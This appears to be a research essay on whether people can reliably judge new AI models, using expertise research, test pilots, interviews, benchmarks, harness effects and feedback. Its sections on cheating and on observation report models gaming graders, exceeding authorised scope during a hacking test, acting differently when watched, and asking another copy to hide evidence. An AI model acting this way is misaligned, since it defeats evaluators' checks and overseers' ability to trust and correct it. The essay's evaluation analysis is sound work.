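Kahneman and Klein summarise a review by James Shanteau, which found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors, whom Kahneman and Klein give as examples of fractionated expertise, are on both lists.

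Shanteau associated ten features of a task with good performance. The table applies them to the assessment of a new AI model.

| Feature | Present in model assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | Partly | A finished version is fixed, but its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a successor soon replaces it |
| Experts judge things, not behaviour | Mostly no | A model is a manufactured thing, but assessors judge how it behaves in response to them |
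| Experts agree about what they see | Partly | Two engineers can agree that a program fails, but early users of Mythos Preview disagreed about how useful it was |
| The problems are fairly predictable | Unclear | It depends on how closely new models resemble earlier ones |
| People expect some errors | Partly | A company can repair an awkward personality after launch, but a missed weapons capability could be catastrophic |
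| The task is repetitive | Partly | Staff check a model's code every day but decide about a capability threshold only a few times a year |
| Feedback is available | For some judgements | Logs can confirm a suspected fault, but a quiet month can't confirm that a danger is absent |
| Objective analysis is available | For some judgements | Software can check a proof or a program, but not research taste |
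| The problem breaks into parts | Partly | A coding job has steps, but "could it replace our researchers?" has no agreed list of parts |
| Decision aids are common | Partly | Assessors have scored tests and searchable transcripts, but the tests help less once models do very well on them |

Several entries depend on which judgement the assessor is making. Finding faults in a model's code has many more of the favourable features than ruling out a danger does.

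The features probably aren't equally important. Fires and weather both change constantly, but fire commanders and weather forecasters are among the standard examples of real expertise. Larrick and Feiler cite a study of meteorologists in which it rained 90% of the time when they forecast a 90% chance of rain. Forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, and they repeat this daily for years. So constant change in AI models doesn't by itself prevent assessors from becoming skilled. A lack of clear outcomes is a more serious obstacle. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, attribute low competence in some professions to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. They also warn of a "process–performance paradox", in which people have an expert's knowledge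 and make decisions quickly but don't perform better.

Shanteau's lists can't show which features matter most, because the features tend to occur together. Grain inspection, for example, is static, repetitive and easy to check. Looking closely at one occupation from each list is more useful.

### Test pilots and the Cooper–Harper scale

Test pilots are the most encouraging comparison for people who assess AI models. They sometimes fly an aircraft that nobody has flown before, and engineers take their opinion of how it handles seriously. Pilots usually give that opinion on a rating scale that George Cooper, a NASA test pilot, and Robert Harper, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published in 1969.

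The scale runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control during some part of the flight). Before the flight, engineers define a task, such as touching down within a marked stretch of runway, and set two standards of performance for it, "desired" and "adequate". The pilot flies the task and then answers up to three questions in order:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
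2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9, and the aircraft needs improvement.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

Short descriptions help the pilot choose within each group. A rating of 4 means the pilot reached the desired standard but had to compensate moderately for the aircraft's faults. A rating of 6 means the pilot had to compensate extensively to reach even the adequate standard. Pilots also explain their ratings in comments, which engineers need in order to know what to fix.

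The rating partly measures the pilot's own effort, so a pilot who says an aircraft was exhausting to land is reporting directly on what the scale is meant to measure. An engineer who says a model is tiring to supervise is in a similar position. But when she says the model couldn't replace her team, she is predicting something she hasn't seen, and her experience of using the model is much less direct evidence for that.

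Pilots' ratings of the same aircraft on the same task agree reasonably well, but they commonly differ by a point or two, which can be enough to turn "satisfactory" into "needs work". The differences can be larger if the aircraft handles badly only when someone flies it aggressively. For this reason, engineers usually want ratings from several pilots.

A good rating also applies only to the task the pilot flew. In 1977, NASA tested the Space Shuttle *Enterprise* by releasing it from the back of a carrier aircraft to glide down. Two crews of experienced test pilots landed it on a dry lake bed four times. On the fifth flight, the pilot had to land at a chosen point on a concrete runway. His corrections fell out of step with the shuttle's delayed response, and it began to oscillate and bounced on landing. This kind of oscillation can happen when a pilot needs precise control and the aircraft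 responds slightly late. NASA then studied the fault and reduced it before a shuttle first flew into space.

This case supports trusting test flights to find faults, because a demanding task exposed the problem almost at once. It gives much less support for trusting them to rule faults out, because four successful landings had not revealed the problem. Although the testers came from an occupation on Shanteau's good list and the vehicle obeyed well-understood physics, they could learn little about a task until somebody had tried it.

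Model assessors lack the stable physics that pilots can rely on. A new aircraft obeys the same laws of motion as the last one, so engineers can predict much of its behaviour in wind tunnels and simulators, and a pilot's sense of what a sluggish control means carries over from one type to another. Developers have no comparable theory for calculating a model's behaviour from its training. Assessors may still learn patterns of behaviour that related models share, but they have to discover from experience how far those patterns extend.

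Assessors often get a model's answer within seconds, although a long task may take hours, but the answer doesn't necessarily give them feedback on their judgement. A pilot who moves the stick and sees the nose rise too far learns from the movement that the control is too sensitive. An assessor who reads a model's fluent explanation of a chemical reaction can tell whether it is right only if she already knows the chemistry or checks it.

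A company could supply the other two advantages, a fixed task and a structured scale. It could give each new model the same set of jobs and ask engineers whether the model finished each one, whether the supervision was tolerable and how much correction the work needed. OpenAI's vibe checks, as the company described them in 2025, were more like open-ended conversations. These may uncover problems that fixed jobs would miss, so a company might want both. But if engineers do different jobs and use their own standards, nobody can tell whether two of them disagree about the model or just tested it differently.

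Structure can hinder experts, though. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by a photograph. Doctors in training did better when they saw the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because they already had a good routine for looking at skin. The Cooper–Harper scale largely avoids this problem because pilots fly the aircraft in their own way and answer the questions afterwards. An AI company could likewise ask experienced testers to use a model before showing them its test scores or a list of suspected faults.

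Test pilot schools teach what earlier pilots learned and let students practise in aircraft that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning and think it can make up for a person's limited experience. It could be especially valuable in AI, where nobody can personally have tested many generations of frontier models. However, Larrick and Feiler warn that professions also pass on mistakes, as doctors did for centuries when they taught one another to bleed patients.

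### Selection interviews

Personnel selectors are on Shanteau's list of occupations whose experts tend to perform poorly, and a hiring interview resembles a short session with a new model. The interviewer meets someone nobody in the company has worked with, talks for perhaps an hour and forms a strong impression. That impression has to predict months or years of work on other tasks.

The feedback is also one-sided. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they passed over would have done. Suppose a manager hires ten graduates of famous universities, and eight do well. She may conclude that a famous university is a good sign. But if eight in ten applicants she rejected would also have done well, the university was no guide to performance. She can't discover this from the people she hired, no matter how many years she spends hiring.

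*Experts learn to disagree—and that's not a bad thing* uses a mathematical model to study decisions that affect what feedback experts receive. In the model, experts' opinions drift apart as they gain experience, and they become increasingly biased towards whichever option provides less feedback, which in hiring is rejection. A plausible reason is that a manager becomes stricter after a bad hire but gets no feedback showing when she has become too strict. The paper presents decision-dependent feedback as one of several possible explanations for disagreement among experts.

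Interviews predict job performance much better when they are structured. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers against set standards. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall opinion. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens estimated the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

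These correlations can be converted into the chance that the higher-rated of two candidates is also the better worker. If ratings and performance both follow a normal distribution, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. It is about 56% for an unstructured interview and about 64% for a structured one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Like the managers, the researchers had performance records only for the people who were hired, but they wanted to know how well interviews work among all applicants. The people hired differ less from one another than the applicants did, which usually makes the correlation between interview ratings and job performance look smaller than it is, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and his colleagues argued that earlier analyses had often adjusted it too much. The best-known earlier estimates, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published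 in 1998, were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. The exact figures depend on a disputed correction, but structured interviews have the higher correlation in both analyses.

Interviewers don't easily notice how little they have learned. In experiments that Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson published in 2013, students predicted other students' grades less accurately after an unstructured interview than when they relied on background information such as earlier grades. Some interviewees answered questions according to a random rule, and their interviewers still felt that they had learned something. People can build a coherent picture of someone from almost any set of answers. They could easily build one of a language model after an hour with it, because it produces coherent answers on nearly any subject.

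Interviews have a poor record, but Kahneman found in the Israeli army that interviewers' intuition became useful once they had collected the right information and delayed their verdict. The army's existing interviews predicted very little, so he had interviewers ask factual questions about six separate traits and score each trait before moving on. The interviewers disliked this, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating based on intuition. The new interviews predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old ones, and the intuitive rating did about as well as the sum of the six scores.

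Larrick and Feiler's account of American football is also more encouraging. Players whom professional teams choose earlier in the annual draft tend to have better careers, so scouts can judge new players to some extent. Unlike most interviewers, scouts have watched the candidates play the sport they will be hired to play. But no team is reliably better than the others at choosing, because they have all invested heavily in scouting. Similarly, experience may make an AI company's testers better than novices without making them better than a rival's testers.

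People who assess models have some advantages over interviewers. They can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, or start again from the same point with one detail changed. Working with a model daily for weeks is more like a trial period than an interview. A developer can also keep testing a version it decided not to release. Those tests wouldn't show everything the version would have done in public, but they would provide some of the feedback that managers never get about rejected applicants.

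Model assessors, like job interviewers, may also see unrepresentative behaviour. Applicants are on their best behaviour because they know someone is judging them, and some models' output includes suspicions that they are being tested. Larger samples don't solve this if the model behaves differently in every test from how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Specialists who judge answers in their own field

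A company may try to get around these difficulties by asking people to judge only what they already know, with doctors reading a model's medical answers and lawyers reading its legal ones. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach using Kahneman and Klein's conditions. It argues that important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence work may "arguably" meet them, as may some judging of sensitive content, because these fields contain real regularities and professionals get enough feedback to learn them.

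The paper argues that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and need independent evaluation based on expert judgement. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The paper's plan for test questions also leaves room for tasks specific to a customer. This interest is a reason to look closely at how far the evidence supports the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

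The paper also cites Shanteau in support, although his list of occupations where experts perform poorly includes intelligence analysts and court judges, and physicians are on both that list and the list of good performers. The paper partly avoids this objection by claiming only that important tasks in these fields may qualify. But a customer would then need to know which tasks do, and "medicine" or "law" is too broad.

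So far, Forum AI has tested the method on how AI models report news. Senior specialists explained how they judged particular answers, and the company turned their reasoning into written standards. Two specialists who had not helped write the standards for judging sources then applied them separately. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and wanted at least 0.67. The results below come from test items the researchers had set aside.

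| What the two specialists judged | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a cited source belongs to | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.51–0.78 |

Agreement was strong on the type of source, which has fairly objective markers. It was moderate on the other questions and fell just short of the target for political lean. Only two specialists did each task, so the study can't show whether another pair would have agreed as closely.

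The specialists' agreement also doesn't show that they were right. Two people who apply the same rule will often agree even if the rule is bad, and no later event reveals whether an answer was neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as objective truth. The specialists were also following detailed standards, which the company had revised when people disagreed, so the experiment didn't test free impressions. It therefore fits the interview research better than it fits a defence of vibe checks, because people agree more when they use a shared procedure, and some of their judgement has gone into writing it.

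Doctors get better feedback on their judgments than people who judge political neutrality, because patients recover or get worse, although emergency doctors often don't learn the long-term outcome. Goldfarb and colleagues give the example of a clinician who checks whether an answer reflects how urgent a problem is and separates established treatments from disputed ones. A novice might pay more attention to the answer's length or tone. If the clinician learned to make these distinctions over years of treating patients, she is probably skilled at judging that answer.

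Judging the whole model is a different task. Larrick and Feiler report that expertise transfers very little from one domain to another, and the clinician has learned from patients, not from language models. Some of the cues she relies on may mislead her. A colleague who uses technical terms correctly and reasons clearly about a difficult case usually knows the basics, but a model can do both and still make an elementary mistake in its next answer. Her questions may also be more precise than those of a worried patient, who may leave out the most important symptom.

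Even if the clinician judged every answer correctly, she could still misjudge the model by reading too few conversations. Suppose that the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 medical conversations. If she reads 50 typical conversations, the chance that she sees no dangerous advice is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. She would have to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. After 50 good answers, she may sincerely believe that the model is safe for patients, although it would still harm people when used by the public on a large scale.

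## Records of successive models and whether they are regular enough to learn from

Fires differ, but they are alike enough that a commander can apply what he learned from earlier ones to the next. Experience with earlier AI models will likewise help an assessor judge a new release if it resembles them closely enough. Otherwise, she may be relying on patterns that no longer hold.

Some releases are clearly new cases of a familiar kind. METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk incremental improvement, with no change to its architecture or training incentives that mattered for the risks under study. METR sums up a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend.

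Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were closer to a new kind of model. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that on three of four measures, scores jumped with reasoning models and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Researchers can use Epoch AI's records to check how well older models predict newer ones.

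### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, rank the same models. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

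Because the scores agree so well, Epoch combines them in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale. Epoch uses a formula of the same family for a separate index of mathematical ability, where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

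P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, which is 23 percentage points higher. Going from five units above to six adds less than half a point, so a saturated test no longer separates good models from better ones.

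Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to estimate how much of the variation between models a single ability can explain. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. The first such sum captured about half, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A factor that explains half the variance has a correlation of about 0.7 with a typical benchmark. Someone who could sense a model's general ability perfectly, and knew nothing else about it, could therefore predict its score on such a benchmark with roughly that accuracy. In the terms of the lens model, this is a fairly regular environment.

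That figure probably overstates how closely benchmarks agree on the models an assessor has to compare. Epoch's data include models released years apart, and newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which Epoch warns inflates the correlations. Similarly, shoe size correlates well with reading ability among all the children in a school, because both increase with age, but it predicts little among ten-year-olds. The assessor has to distinguish a new model from last month's, and benchmarks may agree much less on models released so close together.

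Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year found only one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to sets of tests that don't cover enough kinds of ability.

For someone who has tried a model on a few tasks, the reason the scores rise together matters more. In what Epoch calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at very different tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. But an engineer who finds a model excellent at her own work has learned something about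 how it would do at chemistry only if the world is deep. If it is contingent, she has mostly learned that the developer worked on tasks like hers.

Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. Models that scored high on this pattern were good at long tasks with tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this at once as a description of Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it seems to have lasted. In September 2026, Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. An experienced user could plausibly have expected that from the two companies'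 earlier models. This is some regularity, but it comes from the companies' priorities and could disappear if those changed.

### How well the past predicts the next model

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise has been steady. A straight line at that rate, starting from o1-mini's score of 136.6, passes within 3 points of every later record up to June 2026. The same line gives about 164 for a new record in early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

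The same data show that the trend can fail. In June 2024 the best model scored 130. Models without long reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace the best model would have reached about 142 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The pace may have changed again at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. So the trend is a good guide for some months ahead, as long as nobody finds a substantially better way to make models.

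Equal steps on the index also needn't be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, and an increase from 115 to 130 isn't really the same as one from 85 to 100. When the index rises in a straight line, the improvement users experience may be much less regular.

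ARC-AGI-3 is a good example. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve, and its score compares the efficiency of the player's actions with a human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out within about five months of one another, and the capability index rose by only about 7 points from the first to the last. On ARC-AGI-3, with the organisers' standard setup, they scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%.

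These jumps may reflect quite regular gains in ability. If the scores follow an S-shaped curve like the one above, each step corresponds to a gain of about 3 units of ability. This is only a possible explanation, because three scores can't establish a curve and the formula was meant for the chance of a correct answer. The regularity wouldn't have helped anyone relying on impressions, who would have seen one model fail at nearly everything and the next fail at most things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the test's designers had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, but in one configuration Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

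### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines, among other things, the model's instructions and tools and how much it can remember. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

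| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness, where a little reasoning was apparently worse than none, but it hardly mattered with the other harness. An assessor who tried the model in only one of these twelve configurations could have concluded that it was hopeless at unfamiliar games or almost perfect at them.

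OpenAI's staff had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when they looked through the model's attempts, they thought it "didn't appear too bright", as ARC Prize had thought of its predecessor. The model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They then noticed that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. After they changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this finding.

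The staff were right that the player seemed lost, but they first attributed this to the model alone, when it came from the model and the software together. This cue, as Kahneman and Klein would call it, doesn't make the environment irregular, since discarding memory has a stable effect that people can learn. But they can learn it only if they know what the software does, and an ordinary user of a chat program usually doesn't.

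A change of harness also makes it hard to compare a new model with the memory of an old one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% even though Astra was run with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the Standard harness. Similarly, a programmer who tries a new model in a new coding tool may credit the model with an improvement that came from the tool.

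### Cheating and uneven ability

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different results, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. For example, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

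| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It used the long-term trend in capabilities, and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

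That conclusion was probably right. Epoch's index puts Sol at 161, slightly below Claude Fable 5, which was already out. But when an evaluator uses the trend to replace a failed measurement, the result can't count as new evidence that the trend still holds. If several evaluators did this in succession, they could all miss a model that departed from the trend.

Estimates can be very uncertain even for models that don't cheat. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its limit. Both cases mean that the record an assessor might learn from is becoming less precise for the models she most needs to judge, though neither proves that models' abilities are erratic.

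Models that can do a hard task often fail at an easier one of the same sort, which also goes against what people tend to expect of each other. According to OpenAI, Sol had solved longstanding problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, but it scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. The harness explains much of that gap, but the model didn't reach the estimated human average even with better settings.

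A more general pattern is easier to learn. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. This training is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested some tasks with vaguer measures of success in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

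Epoch found something similar in its study of acceleration, where the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and its scores showed no acceleration. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a change. Still, whether a computer could have marked the task during training is a better cue for an assessor than whether the task would be hard for a person.

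### Behaviour, and cues that can change when someone watches

A developer can change a model's behaviour much more abruptly than its overall ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether models stay within their authorised scope when a task is very difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the next flagship, Astra, did so 0% of the time. These are the developer's own figures from one test, but if they are even roughly right, someone who had learned from months of using Sol when to expect trouble would have been badly wrong about Astra.

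A result of 0% is also hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently if it recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol and saw it reasoning about the evaluation environment. Such observations, like the suspicions that Anthropic's November models expressed, come from what a model writes, so they miss any recognition it doesn't write down. They also don't establish that a model that expresses suspicion would have acted differently if it had not been suspicious.

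A model may behave better when it detects a test. Its developer may also train away the signs that assessors have come to rely on, which could remove the bad tendency or only teach the model to conceal it. Fire commanders don't face either problem, because the smoke from a burning building doesn't change when a commander watches it or learns to read it.

METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would therefore probably catch something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. So a clean record may be a good sign in one model and a bad sign in its successor, and an assessor can't tell which it is from experience with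 the earlier model.

People can develop skill at judging others despite concealment. Poker players try to mislead one another, but people still become good at reading them because players often have to show their cards at the end of a hand. An assessor would need something equivalent, such as records of what the model did when it had no reason to suspect a test. METR thinks that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

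### Which judgements the regularity supports

Finding faults requires the least regularity between models. A reviewer who has seen Sol extract a hidden answer will look for the same trick in the next model. If she finds it, she can prove it from the logs, and if she doesn't, she has wasted only a few minutes. Past faults only have to be a reasonable guide to where to look, and they probably are for both capability and behaviour.

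Comparisons between models are more reliable when the difference is large. GPT-5.6 Sol came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 and scored 2.4 points higher on Epoch's index, but the 90% interval for each model is more than 5 points wide. When dozens of benchmarks can barely separate two models, a general feeling that one is smarter deserves little trust. Narrower comparisons are more reliable. Someone who gives both models the same kind of work in the same software can learn which handles that work better. Users can also learn differences in manner, such as how clearly each model writes, because they observe these directly.

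An engineer's work is regular enough for her to learn which tasks she can hand over to a model, because her tasks are similar from week to week. What she learns holds until the model or the tool changes. She has much less basis for predicting how useful the model will be for other people's work or for research in general. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can manage, and that the gap is widening. Naam is a commentator drawing on data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use, which may not represent other workplaces. But his explanation, that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks while real work is messier, is plausible.

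Assessors can partly rule out dangerous capabilities. The steady index gives decent grounds for expecting that the next model won't be far ahead of the last one overall. But dangerous capabilities are usually specific, and scores on specific tests can jump, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Assessors also have to allow for future harnesses, because a model that looks weak in current software may do much better in later software. For behaviour, the first condition fails, because assessors rely on an absence of warning signs, and both the model and its developer can suppress those signs without removing the danger.

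### Whether scored tests have the same problem

This is not a reason for companies to trust benchmark scores instead, because a score is only a cue. The formulas that did well against clinicians used cues to predict known outcomes. To build such a formula for AI models, someone has to connect scores to the outcome that matters, such as whether a model speeds up research or helps a criminal, and then check the connection on real cases.

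Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing judgement with a formula are mostly hard to meet here. It is hard to be confident in the list of variables when two obscure memory settings can triple a score. The criterion isn't reliable if a model's time horizon can be 11 hours or over 270 depending on a marking rule. Few of the many past models resemble the current frontier. Conditions also change quickly enough to make a test obsolete. One company's flagship went from 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 to a near-perfect score in about two months, and the harness changed too. Only the cost is clearly acceptable. ARC Prize's best run of Astra cost about $19,000, which is little for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model.

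Tests are therefore weak for many of the same reasons as impressions. If a model behaves well only in situations that look like tests, both will give a misleading picture of it. *ADELE* and the other attempts to find the structure behind the scores may eventually help with the list of variables, but they can't supply a record of harmful outcomes.

A substantial advantage of scored tests is that other people can reanalyze or rerun them. METR could publish three estimates for Sol because it had a stated rule and could apply two others to the same attempts. OpenAI could trace a low score to two settings because it could rerun the same games with those settings changed. Nobody can check a researcher's impression that a model is weaker than its predecessor by recalculating it without the cheating.

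Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, claim that an expert who interacts with a system for just a few hours can gain much more insight than benchmarks provide. They point out that passing a bar exam hardly makes a program fit to practise law, and that developers can train for a test once it becomes a target. The expert would know that they were dealing with a program and would receive information about its architecture. For specialised tasks, they suggest a panel that includes an AI expert and a subject expert.

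The paper supports the claim with one citation and no experiment of its own, and is mainly about building a store of human knowledge for machines to use. Yet the claim is plausible for some purposes. In a few hours, an expert can follow up a strange answer, vary the question and work out why the system went wrong, whereas a fixed benchmark just records another failure. But a few hours aren't enough to estimate how often a rare failure occurs, and they can't show the expert how the system behaves when nobody is examining it.

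Sol's results on the puzzle games partly support both sides. The score of 7.8% didn't show what caused it, and OpenAI's staff found the cause by reading through the model's attempts, much as Chaudhri and colleagues would recommend. But their first impression from that reading was that the model wasn't very bright, and they learned how much of the low score was due to the harness only by changing the settings and scoring the games again.

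## Records of what assessors learn after a judgement

OpenAI's staff found out why GPT-5.6 Sol had played its puzzle games so badly by changing two settings and running the games again. Kahneman and Klein's second condition is practice with prompt and clear feedback of this kind. People who assess AI models get such feedback on some of their judgements, but on others it comes months late or never.

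### What would prove each judgement wrong

| Judgement | What would show that it was wrong | How soon | How clearly | Would the assessor hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | The logs or a second run don't support the suspicion | Minutes to days | Very clearly, if a computer can check it | Usually, because she checks it herself |
| Comparing two models | Blind tests or users' choices favour the other model | Days to weeks | Fairly clearly for a narrow task, poorly for "smarter" | Often, if the company shares the results |
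| Estimating usefulness | People get as much done without the model | Weeks to months | Poorly, because nobody sees the same work done both ways | Rarely, unless the company runs a trial |
| Ruling out a danger | The model does the harmful thing, or helps someone do it | Months, or never | Clearly if it happens, but silence is ambiguous | Only if somebody notices, traces it to the model and passes it on |

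Finding a fault comes closest to meeting the condition, but an engineer gets feedback only on the claims she checks, and she checks only those that seem suspicious. Suppose a model makes 100 false reports in a month, and she challenges 30 of its reports, of which 27 turn out to be false. Being right nine times out of ten will feel like skill, but she has missed 73 false reports without knowing it. To find out, she would also have to check a random sample of the reports that looked fine, or take a known-answer test, in which the organisers already know what is wrong with the model.

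Assessors also get some feedback on comparisons, although it is easy to misread. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. Training for the first included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Training for the second left out these exercises and added penalties for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

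After further experiments, Anthropic called leaving out the exercises a mistake that had probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. It also dropped its suspicion that the exercises had done much to make the model lazy. The employees may have been right that the second version was easier to use, but the two versions differed in more than one way, so nobody could tell from their preference which change they liked. The harm also appeared in situations they hadn't been comparing.

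Estimates of usefulness are harder to check. In the biology trial of Mythos 5.2, some participants said they couldn't have finished in time unaided. They can't test this now, because they have seen how to do the task. A company can compare people who are given the model with people who aren't, but an engineer who judges from her own work has no such comparison.

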